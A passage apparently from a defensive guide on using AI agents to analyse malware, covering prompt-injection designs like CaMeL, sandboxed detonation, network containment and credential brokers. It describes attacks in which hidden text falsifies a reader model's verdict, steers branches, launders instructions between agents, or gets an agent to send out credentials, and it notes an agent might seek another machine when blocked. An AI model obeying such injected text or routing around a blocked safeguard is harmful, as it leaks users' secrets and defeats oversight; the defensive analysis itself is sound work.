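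| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and fills in fixed fields | Falsify the answers about its own file |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads the package | Falsify the values that the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reader | Falsify values and influence which branch of the program runs |
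| Context minimisation | The system removes the package's text before the model writes its next answer | Influence whatever the model extracted earlier |

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

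Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of a package's installation script. The privileged model requests the script, which the controller fetches and stores under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the script to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the analyst. Throughout, the privileged model sees only the labels. Willison allows it to see the quarantined model's answer only when that answer is chosen from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked it.

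Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and less pleasant to use. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind also pointed out a gap in it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has altered the notes, it may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then follows its plan correctly but sends the document to the wrong person.

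CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues designed, closes this gap in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step involves untrusted text.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from untrusted text counts as untrusted too.
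4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It might let an email go to a known address and ask the user about any other.

The tags are a modern version of Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because authority depends on the particular piece of data. But someone has to write and maintain the policies and answer the requests for approval.

The policies matter because a plan can let untrusted content determine the agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reran CaMeL on a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. It reports that CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, and that the attack succeeded in two trials with policy checks off. A malware team could make the same mistake by asking an agent to follow a sample's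 setup notes.

CaMeL is better suited to preparing a fix than to reading a malware sample. The steps for pinning an old version and running tests are known in advance. An analyst exploring an unfamiliar program usually chooses each step based on the last result, but CaMeL's privileged model never receives those results.

### Why a well-formed report can still be false

All of these designs restrict where hostile text can go, but they cannot ensure that the reader's answer is correct. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a quarantined model reads a job applicant's CV and returns the years of experience as a number. Hidden text in the CV can still get it to return the wrong number. The answer fits the format and no instruction has reached the privileged model, but the candidate has gained an advantage.

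For malware, the equivalent is a form with "harmless" in the verdict field. If the next program skips the test run for packages marked harmless, an attacker can avoid the test by getting that one permitted word into the field. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this problem branch steering. Untrusted data cannot add a step to a CaMeL plan, but it can determine which of the planned branches the program takes. Every branch therefore has to be acceptable even when an attacker chooses it.

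A "harmful" verdict is easier to check than a "harmless" one because the agent can cite specific evidence, such as a function that reads access keys. A program can confirm that the function exists, and a person can read it. A "harmless" verdict covers the whole file, so no single piece of evidence can confirm it. Project Ire's low recall in its test of hard files illustrates this difficulty, even though nothing suggests that those files tried to mislead the model.

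False alarms can help an attacker too. If a new version of a package fixes a security flaw, text that gets an agent to call the update harmful could keep the team on the vulnerable version. The team can safely put a new package on hold after a "harmful" verdict, but somebody should check the evidence before the team rolls back an update it needs.

### When one agent trusts another's summary

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the undue trust between agents that Anthropic warns about. They call it boundary laundering, because one agent's untrusted data becomes another's trusted instruction. They built a system of three GPT-5.2 agents, each protected by CaMeL. One could query a database of job applicants, another could send emails and Slack messages, and a third coordinated the work. The researchers hid an instruction in the database, and the user asked the system to send a summary of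 the applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the hidden instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers had configured no extra security policies, and a suitable policy on outgoing email might have blocked the message.

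Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can use by name but cannot read. In the package example, the ordinary program that writes the preparing agent's task from fixed fields does a similar job.

### The cost in completed tasks

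Stricter separation makes agents less capable, but estimates of the loss vary widely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each pattern without measuring them. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the separate channels of multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

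The researchers ran these tests without security policies, so the figures don't account for tasks that a policy would have blocked. The difference could be large. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports reruns in which CaMeL blocked every attack once its policies were on, but completed far fewer tasks.

Another comparison uses AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks such as answering emails and making payments. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks (about 30%) when no attack was present, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. SecureClaw is a competitor, and adapting CaMeL to the test may have put it at a disadvantage. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports 67% for the original system on the same collection, but its reference for that figure leads to an unrelated paper.

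None of these tests involved malware, so it is unknown how much separation would reduce an agent's usefulness to a team that analyses suspicious packages. The results for the strongest models suggest that this loss will shrink as models improve at planning. A team can also limit the loss by letting the reading agent explore freely inside a sandbox that holds nothing of value and applying the strict rules to what it hands over. This avoids most of CaMeL's planning restrictions.

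## How is a suspicious program run in isolation?

Reading a sample does not settle what it does when it runs, so the team also detonates it, meaning they deliberately run it in a sandbox and record its behaviour. Most of the methods predate AI agents. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) is one of the fullest accounts, written after six years of operating a malware "farm", a set of deliberately infected machines behind a gateway that controlled all their traffic. An agent can request a run and interpret part of the result, but ordinary programs should carry out the run itself.

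### One detonation, step by step

Take version 3.1.5 of the date-formatting package, which the monitoring tool caught opening a file of access keys. Detonating it takes six steps.

1. The system starts a machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine in a known clean state. The team prepares the snapshot once, with an operating system, the tools that install packages, fake keys and some ordinary-looking files. Each run writes its changes to a temporary disk, so the snapshot stays clean.

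2. The sample goes in, identified by its hash. In GQ, a script on the fresh machine asked for the file at a fixed address, and the server that controlled the network answered in place of a real web server. The machine therefore needed no connection to the store of samples. A shared folder would be simpler, but it would also give the sample a way to reach the host.

3. Software outside the machine starts recording before the package runs. A gateway can capture the network traffic, and the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can observe files and processes inside. GQ recorded traffic twice, once on the farm's side of the gateway and again where it left for the internet. The second recording showed what had actually got out.

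4. The machine installs the package and keeps running for a fixed time. Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues, in *SoK*, a review of 84 papers that used malware sandboxes, recommend starting with two minutes and then trying other limits. Some events should end a run early. GQ could shut down a machine that began sending one recipient too many connection requests.

5. The hypervisor stops the machine, and outside software reads the temporary disk and assembles the record. The analyst receives all of it, while the preparing agent's task contains only yes-or-no answers and counts.

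6. The system deletes the machine and its disk. NVIDIA recommends managing the life of every agent sandbox so that code and secrets do not build up in it. On a detonation machine, the leftovers could include working malware.

Running a program for two minutes is a compromise. In early 2006, GQ captured 66 worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, and Kreibich and colleagues measured how long each took to infect the next machine. Some needed only a few seconds, while the slowest took more than seven minutes. A two-minute run would have missed the slowest worm's most revealing behavior, infecting another machine.

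A sample can be observed for longer without occupying a machine continuously. Alrawi and colleagues describe a project that ran each sample for two minutes a day over 33 to 88 days, saving the machine's state after each run and resuming from it the next day. The saved state contains live malware, so a team using this method has to store it as carefully as the sample.

### Six kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host the program can touch directly. A process sandbox runs the program as an ordinary process on the host but applies rules to it. A container gives the program its own view of the files and network but still uses the host's kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and a full virtual machine simulates a complete computer. The program can also run on a separate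 physical machine.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Failure that breaks it | Time to start | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | The kernel, plus any files the rules allow | A kernel flaw or an overly generous rule | About 6 ms, measured | Inspection tools and short scripts |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | A kernel flaw | About 300 ms, measured | The company's own builds and tests |
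| gVisor | A limited part of the kernel, behind the substitute | A flaw in the substitute kernel or in the part it still uses | About 200 ms, not measured | Linux programs with ordinary needs |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The processor and a small hypervisor | A hypervisor flaw | About 100 ms, not measured | Suspicious Linux packages |
| Full virtual machine | The processor and a larger hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device | A full system start, unless resumed from a snapshot | Windows and desktop malware |
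| Separate hardware | The network and the reinstallation system | A network opening, or malware that survives reinstallation | About 6 minutes in 2011, measured | Malware that avoids virtual machines |

The start times are only a rough guide. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command in Sandlock, in Docker and without a sandbox, all on one workstation. They also list figures for gVisor and Firecracker, which they did not benchmark. The six-minute figure comes from GQ, where physical machines restarted over the network, received a fresh copy of Windows and restarted again. Restoring the system from a hidden part of the disk instead took about ten minutes, but could be done on all the machines at once.

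For detonation, the differences in startup time among the faster options hardly matter. A microVM that starts in 100 milliseconds adds less than 0.1% to a two-minute run, and a container that starts in 300 milliseconds adds 0.25%, so the team saves almost no time by choosing a weaker boundary. Physical machines are much slower because they need six minutes of reinstallation after each two-minute run. One machine can process 180 samples a day, compared with almost 720 for a virtual machine that resumes quickly.

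Start-up time matters more elsewhere in the system. An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, would wait about nine seconds of every minute for containers to start. A light sandbox is reasonable for an agent testing the company's own code. However, Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM when several customers share a machine and some are hostile. NVIDIA also advises keeping the sandbox's kernel separate from the host's.

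The sample's operating system often determines which kind of isolation will work. Sandlock, gVisor and the usual microVMs run Linux programs, so a Windows sample needs a full virtual machine or a physical machine. A macOS sample such as Gaslight needs a Mac environment.

A sandbox with a strong boundary can still expose the host through features added for convenience. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) is a microVM sandbox for running coding agents on Apple computers. The untrusted agent cannot reach the host's kernel directly and would have to break out through the program that runs the virtual machine. However, SideKernel automatically gives the sandbox read and write access to the user's current folder and makes network services that start inside the sandbox available on the host. Prasakis accepts these risks to make the tool pleasant for programmers, but a machine used to run suspicious programs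 should have neither feature.

Convenience affects whether people use a sandbox at all. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38%) currently ran the agents in a sandbox, although a third of respondents worked in security. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of useful features, as many as Docker's agent sandbox, but its developer ran the tests and nobody has formally reviewed its security. The paper gives no start-up times.

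Whichever type of sandbox the team chooses, it should assume that the sample will gain full control inside it. Rules enforced by the sandbox's own kernel would then no longer help. Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and only the two outside that machine's kernel would still work after such a takeover.

Isolation also makes a program harder for defenders to monitor. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their usual security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and for now they have to collect event logs afterwards. A team that runs malware in isolation cannot count on its ordinary monitoring either, so it has to plan from the start to record activity from outside the sandbox.

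### How much network to allow

Many samples do little until they contact a server. They may need it to get instructions, download a second program or check that the internet works. If the team lets them connect, they may attack somebody else. The options range from complete isolation to an open connection.

| Network | What the sample can reach | What the team can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
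| None | Nothing | Files opened, programs started and failed attempts to connect | The sample may stop early |
| Simulated | Servers run by the team that imitate the internet | Where the sample sends requests and what data it tries to send | The imitation may not convince it |
| Filtered | Chosen real servers, for narrow kinds of request | The attacker's instructions and further programs | A permitted request may still do harm |
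| Live | Anything on the internet | The fullest range of behaviour | Theft, spam and attacks on other people |

GQ handled each connection separately. Its gateway could forward the traffic, slow it down, drop it, redirect it to another machine, reflect it to a server inside the farm or rewrite its contents. With rewriting, the sample could request a file from a real server and receive a different response, or the controlling server could impersonate a machine that did not exist.

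Kreibich and colleagues first blocked all outside access for a new sample and redirected every connection it attempted to a "sink" server, which accepted the traffic without giving a meaningful reply. From these attempts, they worked out which traffic probably fetched instructions and which was an attack. They then allowed the first kind as narrowly as they could, for instance by permitting only requests to read a page whose address followed a particular pattern, and ran the sample again. They repeated this until the sample could receive instructions but could not attack anyone outside.

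Their experience shows why an analyst should not base these rules on a sample's reputation. In 2008 the team was running part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers. Articles often said at the time that Storm's relay machines did nothing malicious themselves. The team still redirected all other traffic from the relays to the sink, which recorded attempts to log in to websites and insert harmful code into their pages. A looser policy based on the published descriptions would have let those attacks through.

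Even traffic that looks harmless can have consequences. The spam program Waledac stopped working when the sink did not greet it as Google's mail server would, so in 2009 the team allowed one test message to reach Gmail. The machines' addresses soon appeared on a public blocklist because Google had recognised an unusual word in the program's own greeting. The team then stopped allowing test messages and instead had the sink fetch the greeting from the real mail server and repeat it to the malware.

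Kreibich and colleagues remained optimistic that they could always prevent harm, even if some samples then failed to work. They thought this would hold until attacks and instructions became so mixed that nobody could tell them apart. But they had no automatic way to verify that their network rules worked as intended. The Botlab team, which had built an earlier system for studying spam, feared that even a harmless-looking message could cause other infected machines to send harmful traffic, and stopped adding new samples.

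Contact with real servers also makes results hard to repeat. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that the state of those servers, which the sandbox cannot control, affects what the sample does. A package that steals keys today may do nothing next week because its author has shut down the server. Simulated servers that always give the same answers remove this source of variation, but the analysis then misses whatever the real server would have sent.

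A simulated network is enough for the date-formatting package. The team has to decide whether to keep version 3.1.5 out of its software, and the package's three attempts to send out the fake keys are enough evidence to decide. If an investigator later needs to know what the package downloads next, a person can approve a separate run with a filtered connection, on a machine that holds no private data. The reading agent should not be able to choose this kind of run, because text in the sample could persuade it to do so.

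Automation could make live runs safer. *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds* (Alwabel, Shi and colleagues, 2014) proposed combining realistic emulation with automatic, fine-grained containment so that novices could experiment with live malware. For a small security team, it is more cautious to start by having a person approve a few narrow exceptions.

### Why a quiet run proves little

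Malware can check for signs that it is on an analysis machine and, if it finds them, do nothing harmful or exit. These signs may include differences between a virtual machine and ordinary hardware, traces of monitoring tools, and a lack of the documents, browsing history or mouse movements expected on a computer someone uses. Some samples wait until the run is over.

Alrawi and colleagues measured how much the choice and preparation of a sandbox can matter by running 1,471 recent Windows samples from eight malware families in two sandboxes, for at most two minutes each. The first was VMRay, a commercial product that observes the sample from outside. They added 280 fake documents, 18 common programs, and a script that moved the mouse and pressed keys. The second was Cuckoo, a free sandbox, which they ran with close to its default settings.

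Samples were on average 4.5 times as likely to contact a malicious address in the prepared sandbox as in the other one. For Agenttesla, a family that was widespread at the time, 47.5% of samples did so in the prepared sandbox and none in the other. Even in the prepared sandbox, only 26.5% of Formbook samples made contact, and 70.5% failed to run because of their defences against analysis. Another family, Blacknet, made little contact because most of its samples crashed, either because they lacked components they needed or because they were incompatible with Windows 10.

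The two sandboxes were also different products, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fake documents and mouse movements. All the samples were malware that several detection methods had already identified. Malware written for a particular target may be harder to trigger.

These rates make it possible to estimate what a quiet run is worth. Let p be the share of samples in a queue that are malicious, and d the chance that a malicious one reveals itself during a run. If harmless samples never raise a false alarm, the share of quiet samples that are malicious is:

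p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that half the queue is malicious, so p = 0.5. The table applies the formula to the study's detection rates.

| Evidence the team looks for | Malicious samples that show it (d) | Quiet samples that are still malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Agenttesla's network contacts, default sandbox | 0% | 50% |
| Formbook's network contacts, prepared sandbox | 26.5% | 42% |
| Agenttesla's network contacts, prepared sandbox | 47.5% | 34% |
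| Agenttesla's changes to files, prepared sandbox | 74.5% | 20% |

In the default sandbox, a run that showed no harmful behaviour would have given the team no information about Agenttesla. Even at the best of these detection rates, one in five samples that showed no harmful behaviour would still be malicious. The system should therefore record that it saw no harmful behaviour under stated conditions, and never label the sample "harmless".

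Repeating the same run helps little, because the sample can find the same clues again. Changing the type of machine, the installed programs, the date or the length of the run is more useful. If a sample behaves differently on two machines, that difference is worth investigating. Physical machines remove the signs of virtualisation, but samples can still look for monitoring tools, as about 97% of the Formbook samples that failed to run did. Only about 17% of those samples detected the virtual machine. A physical machine also has no hypervisor to record files and processes from outside.

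Reading a program and running it can each reveal what the other misses. Kreibich and colleagues could not explain all of Storm's error codes by either method alone, but they could by switching between the two. An agent could do some of this work. If it finds code in the package that runs only when a certain setting is present, it can choose a run with that setting from the menu. Its interpretation can then be checked against the outside recording.

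### Which older rules still hold?

In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues examined 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. They found that 71% did not describe any safety precautions, and proposed rules for such experiments. VUSec's guidance in *Threats to Validity and Relevance in Security Research* later built on these rules. Kreibich and Paxson worked on both GQ and *Prudent Practices*, so those two papers do not independently confirm each other.

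The rule that monitoring should have higher privileges than the malware is still sound. Alrawi and colleagues found that outside observation was the most common approach in the papers they reviewed, and they recommend it for network traffic. Using an agent is another reason to follow the rule, because a sample that can change its own record can mislead the model as well as the analyst.

Rossow and colleagues also asked researchers to explain why their chosen run time was long enough, a rule supported by the slow worms in GQ. They urged care in generalising from one version of an operating system, and Blacknet's crashes on Windows 10 show why. They treated simulated user activity as merely "nice to have". The later results suggest it deserves more weight, although nobody has separated its effect from that of the other preparations.

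Their advice on internet access is less useful to a security team deciding whether to block a package. They argued that experiments are much more realistic when malware can reach the internet, and that simulated networks are suitable only in exceptional cases. That makes sense for researchers who study how criminal networks operate, but the security team has a narrower question and should start with a simulated network. Their rule to deploy containment and describe it applies in both settings. Alrawi and colleagues followed it in their own experiment, using much the same choices for each connection as GQ.

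Kreibich and colleagues designed GQ on the assumption that malware could not break out of its virtual machine. Such escapes are possible, so the host should hold no production credentials and have no route to the company's other systems.

### Where should the agent's control loop run?

The agent's control loop can run outside the sandbox or inside it, alongside the code the agent executes. Anthropic first ran the loop inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, but later moved it out because Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start.

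In the first version, Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user inside the virtual machine, and the human user's credentials stayed outside. No outside process could exempt a command from the sandbox, whereas one can in Claude Code. When the agent loop runs outside the virtual machine, Claude can still reply if the machine fails and can help fix the problem.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra abilities, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit inside it and tended to break when it was updated. Some needed to work with programs on the user's computer, such as databases.

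The virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs, which is Anthropic's case for the move, but it does not limit the tool servers. These now run on the user's computer like any other installed software, and a misled model might misuse them. Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow. A malware team should not connect any of them to an agent that reads samples.

The case for keeping the agent's loop out of the sample's machine is stronger for detonation than it was for Cowork. A sample that takes control of a machine also controls any loop running there. It could read the agent's conversation, falsify its tool results and send its own requests to the model. A loop inside the machine also needs a connection to the company that hosts the model, so the team can't fully isolate the machine's network.

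Even when the agent's loop runs outside the sample's sandbox, file names and error messages from the sample may still reach the model, so the loop needs its own sandbox. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole programming application along with every helper it starts, and SideKernel runs all of Claude Code inside a microVM. Both arrangements protect the user's computer from the agent but leave the agent exposed to a sample running beside it. A malware team therefore needs two sandboxes, one for the loop and one for the sample, with an ordinary program that passes only a short list of permitted requests between them.

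Such a list can still give the agent some control over a run. It might include accepting an installer's prompt, waiting another five minutes or moving the clock forward. The program between the agent and the detonation machine can perform each listed action and rejects anything else. If no detonation machine is available, the program should report the failure and leave the sample unrun. Otherwise, an agent trying to finish its task might look for another machine to run it on.

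## How can an agent use a service without holding its credentials?

A virtual machine limits what a program can reach outside it, but it doesn't protect a credential stored inside. If an analyst leaves a cloud key on a detonation machine that has any open connection, the sample can send the key to its author, who can use it from another computer. This can happen even if the virtual machine works as intended, and deleting the machine afterwards doesn't revoke the key.

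In a February 2026 exercise by Anthropic, a prompt that came through an employee got Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This was possible only because Claude could open a credentials file and connect to an unfamiliar address. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Blocking either the agent's access to the key file or the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft. With only the connection blocked, a misled agent could still use the key on any permitted service that accepts it. Putting the file out of reach prevents both theft and misuse, so a team should do that first.

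After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The company added a canary string, a distinctive phrase that would show whether an agent had picked up the prompt. A malware team runs the same risk if it pastes text from samples into a shared channel that agents read.

### Where credentials leak into a sandbox

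Environment variables can carry secrets into a sandbox even if the user never meant to share them. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-8634* describes such a flaw in Crabbox, a tool that runs commands in a remote environment. Before version 0.12.0, a malicious repository could make Crabbox forward API tokens and cloud credentials from the user's computer to that environment.

Home directories hold login keys and the settings files of many tools. OSV's *MAL-2026-12055* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a package that, when installed, searched them for login keys, package-registry settings, browser profiles and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for a fixed list of secret environment variables. According to Docker, a malicious package in the s1ngularity campaign looked for an AI coding agent on the machine and told it to search for keys.

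Some sandboxes block access to part of the home directory. GitLab's agent sandbox, for instance, prevents an agent from reading the folder of SSH login keys. But if the sandbox cannot start, the job by default runs without it and only logs a warning. Administrators can configure the job to fail instead.

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, can make a folder on the host visible inside the sandbox by mounting it. In a test published by DZone, the agent could not see login keys outside the mounted folder. According to the article, mounting an entire home directory lets the agent see and change everything in it.

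Cloud servers can also expose credentials that a search of the disk would miss. Many have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can get information about the server and temporary keys for any role assigned to it. Any program that can reach this address can request the keys. The address is usually in the link-local range, which Docker Sandboxes blocks, according to Tessl. A team that runs samples on a cloud server should block the address and assign the server no role.

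Logs can leak secrets. Docker's security announcements include a flaw in Docker Desktop, fixed in July 2025, that wrote sensitive environment variables to diagnostic logs. Similarly, if a build fails and prints its settings, including credentials, an agent that reads the log to find the error receives the credentials too. Finished software can also contain credentials. The security company Flare found exposed keys in 10,456 container images uploaded to the public registry Docker Hub in one month, according to IBTimes UK's *Docker Hub Images Leak Auth Keys*.

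A machine may hold a credential in memory even when its files and settings contain none. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company, a sandbox provider, passed an API credential to a process inside each sandbox when a user logged in. The standard sandbox setup let any user gain administrator rights without a password, so anyone who could run commands in the sandbox could read the credential and impersonate the account. Daytona fixed the flaw on the day a researcher reported it.

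### No credential, or none once the agent starts

In the package example, the reading agent, the disposable machine and the preparing agent all work without credentials. If the suspicious package comes from the company's private package server, the requests run as follows:

1. A small program outside the sandbox logs in to the package server with its own credential.
2. It downloads the package, records its hash and puts a read-only copy in the store.
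3. The system starts the sandbox with that copy and a short list of harmless environment variables, instead of copying the host's.
4. If the agent needs another package, it asks the outside program, which accepts only names from an approved list.

The agent's control loop also runs outside and holds the key for the model, so the sandbox doesn't need that one either.

Some jobs need a credential briefly, usually to install private components. Docker's *Manage credentials* says that in Docker Sandboxes, a program outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests for approved domains while the installation steps run. It stops before the agent starts, unless the domain also receives a credential during normal running, even one listed under another service's name. The team therefore has to check the domains listed for both installation and normal running.

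This order protects the credential from the agent but not from the components. The package in OSV's entry caused harm during installation, when a credential for that stage would still have been active. It is safer to download everything first without running any of it, withdraw the credential and then install. The team should install in a fresh sandbox, because the first one may still contain copies of the credential in settings files or logs.

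### Tokens that expire

Sometimes an agent has to contact a service itself, for example to fetch code from a private repository. The team can then give it a token that works briefly and for one purpose:

1. A scheduler outside the sandbox asks the code-hosting service for a token that can read one named repository for ten minutes.
2. The service checks that the scheduler may ask for this and issues the token.
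3. The scheduler passes the token to the sandbox for this task only.
4. The agent sends the token with each request, and the service checks the expiry time, the repository and the operation.
5. After ten minutes, the service refuses the token. The scheduler can also revoke it earlier.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for the session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

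Suppose a company has 400 repositories and the scheduler starts a job at 10:00. Malicious code in the sandbox copies the token at 10:02, and the team discovers the theft three days later. The table compares a long-lived token that covers the whole organisation with the ten-minute token.

| | Long-lived organisation-wide token | Ten-minute token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the thief can read | 400 | 1 |
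| Repositories the thief can change | 400 | None |
| How long the token keeps working | Three days, until the team revokes it | Eight minutes |
| If nobody ever notices | Access continues | The token still stops at 10:10 |
| Work for the team afterwards | Replace the token everywhere and check 400 repositories for changes | Check what the one repository revealed |

Eight minutes is enough time to copy a repository, so the credential's narrow permission helps more here than its short life. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published container images with decoy keys inside. In the first round of 100 images, bots used 93% of the Amazon cloud keys within five minutes and all of them within fifteen. Expiring those keys ten minutes after publication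 would have prevented at most 7% of the first uses.

Expiry is much more effective against later abuse. Bots tested the decoy OpenAI keys soon after publication, then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody used one key to process more than 18 million tokens of text in less than a day, which emptied the account. The researchers suspect thieves resell working keys. Limited permissions also helped, as nobody spent anything on the AI keys the researchers had restricted. But these keys were left in public, and a thief who targets one company may behave differently.

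Attackers can keep using stolen long-lived credentials after the victim fixes the original weakness. In November 2026, an attacker stole more than 50,000 of them from at least 19,000 machines in about ten days. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* notes that they work until they expire or somebody revokes them. Any password stored in a repository can likewise keep working after the ten-minute token that can read the repository expires, so the team should keep secrets out of its code as well.

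### Workload identity

The scheduler has to prove its own identity before it can get a token. If it does so with a stored password, the team still has a long-lived secret to protect. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform that runs a program vouch for it:

1. The platform starts the job and gives it a signed statement of what the job is, such as "patch preparation, date-formatting project".
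2. The job sends this statement to the service that issues tokens.
3. The issuer verifies the platform's signature and looks up what jobs of this kind may do.
4. The issuer returns a short-lived token for the permitted repository.

The statement should expire quickly and name the issuer it is meant for, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

With this method the team has no password to store, but the platform's statement identifies the whole job, not a particular program inside it. A malware sample running in the same job could request the statement and exchange it for a token. Keys from a metadata service leak in the same way, because the cloud platform gives them to any program on the server. A malware team should therefore give the identity to the scheduler, not the sandbox.

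### How a credential broker works

An agent needs to be able to call a service, but it doesn't have to possess the key. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, describes this as needing the "effect of the credential". A credential broker provides it by sitting between the sandbox and the service. In Docker Sandboxes, a request goes through these steps:

1. The developer stores the real key on the host, normally in the keychain.
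2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, the words "proxy-managed".
3. The agent sends its request with the placeholder where the key would go.
4. The broker, running on the host, matches the request to a service, looks up the key and puts it in the request's header, the part that carries login details.
5. The broker forwards the request, and the reply goes back to the agent.

A broker adds keys to requests from a program that an attacker may control, so it could become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It should make five checks before it adds a key.

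| Check | What the broker must establish | What can happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Which sandbox, agent and version sent the request | A sandbox running a sample uses a key meant for another job |
| Destination | That the request goes to an approved server | The broker sends the key to an attacker |
| Method | Whether the request reads, creates, changes or deletes | An agent that should only read deletes something |
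| Path | Which repository or record the request concerns | Permission for one repository extends to all that the key covers |
| Account | Whose account the request will use | The agent sends data to an attacker's account on an approved service |

Caller checks depend partly on how the team stores its keys. By default, Docker Sandboxes makes a stored key available to every sandbox on the computer, but the developer can limit it to one. A team that examines malware on the same computer should always set that limit.

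A request's method and path matter because one domain often serves many purposes. For example, the same GitHub address handles requests to read a file and to delete a project. The example rules in Docker's documentation specify only a domain, a header and a format, so they can't distinguish between these requests. A team can use a broker that checks the method and path, or limit the token itself at the service. Limiting the token is more reliable for services that put the details of an operation in the request body, which a simple path rule doesn't check.

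Anthropic's proxy for Cowork checks the account by accepting only the session's own token, a rule the company added after data left through an approved domain. The service must also record correctly which user owns each token. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* describes a flaw in which Docker Hub could transfer an existing token to a different user without changing its secret, so whoever had created the token could then act as the new owner. Docker fixed the flaw within four hours of a report on 30 September 2026 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

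A broker also has to limit where in a request it puts the key. For one experimental type of secret, an August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said the broker replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared. By November, the broker replaced it only in headers. The documentation gives no reason for the change, but the narrower rule prevents one kind of leak. Under the older rule, if an agent wrote the placeholder in a public comment on an approved service, the broker would have replaced it with the real key, making the key public.

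Tightening a rule may not affect existing sandboxes. LangChain says its sandboxes keep their stored network settings when they restart, even if the organisation has since changed its policy. The team should delete and recreate its sandboxes after a policy change.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw of November 2026

Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, written by Peyton Kennedy and published on 30 November 2026, describes a flaw in the broker of Docker Sandboxes. Once a developer had approved a third-party kit's (a packaged configuration for agents) use of a key, a later update to the kit could send the real key to an attacker.

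Faisal (2026) reports in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* that Docker recorded each approval under the name of the service, such as "anthropic", without the kit or its version, so an updated kit inherited the old approval. Docker also recorded the approved domains, but the broker never compared them with the destination of a request. According to Docker's documentation, the product would ask for approval again if a kit requested a domain outside the existing approval.

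The microVM's isolation remained intact and the key never entered the sandbox, but the broker, which ran outside it, sent the key to the attacker's server. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a report on a Chinese technology site, the log showed an ordinary permitted connection and did not record that the request carried a key. Anthropic describes a similar problem with misled agents, whose thefts appear in the log as successful, authorised calls. A broker should record the caller, destination and operation each time a credential is used, but never the key itself.

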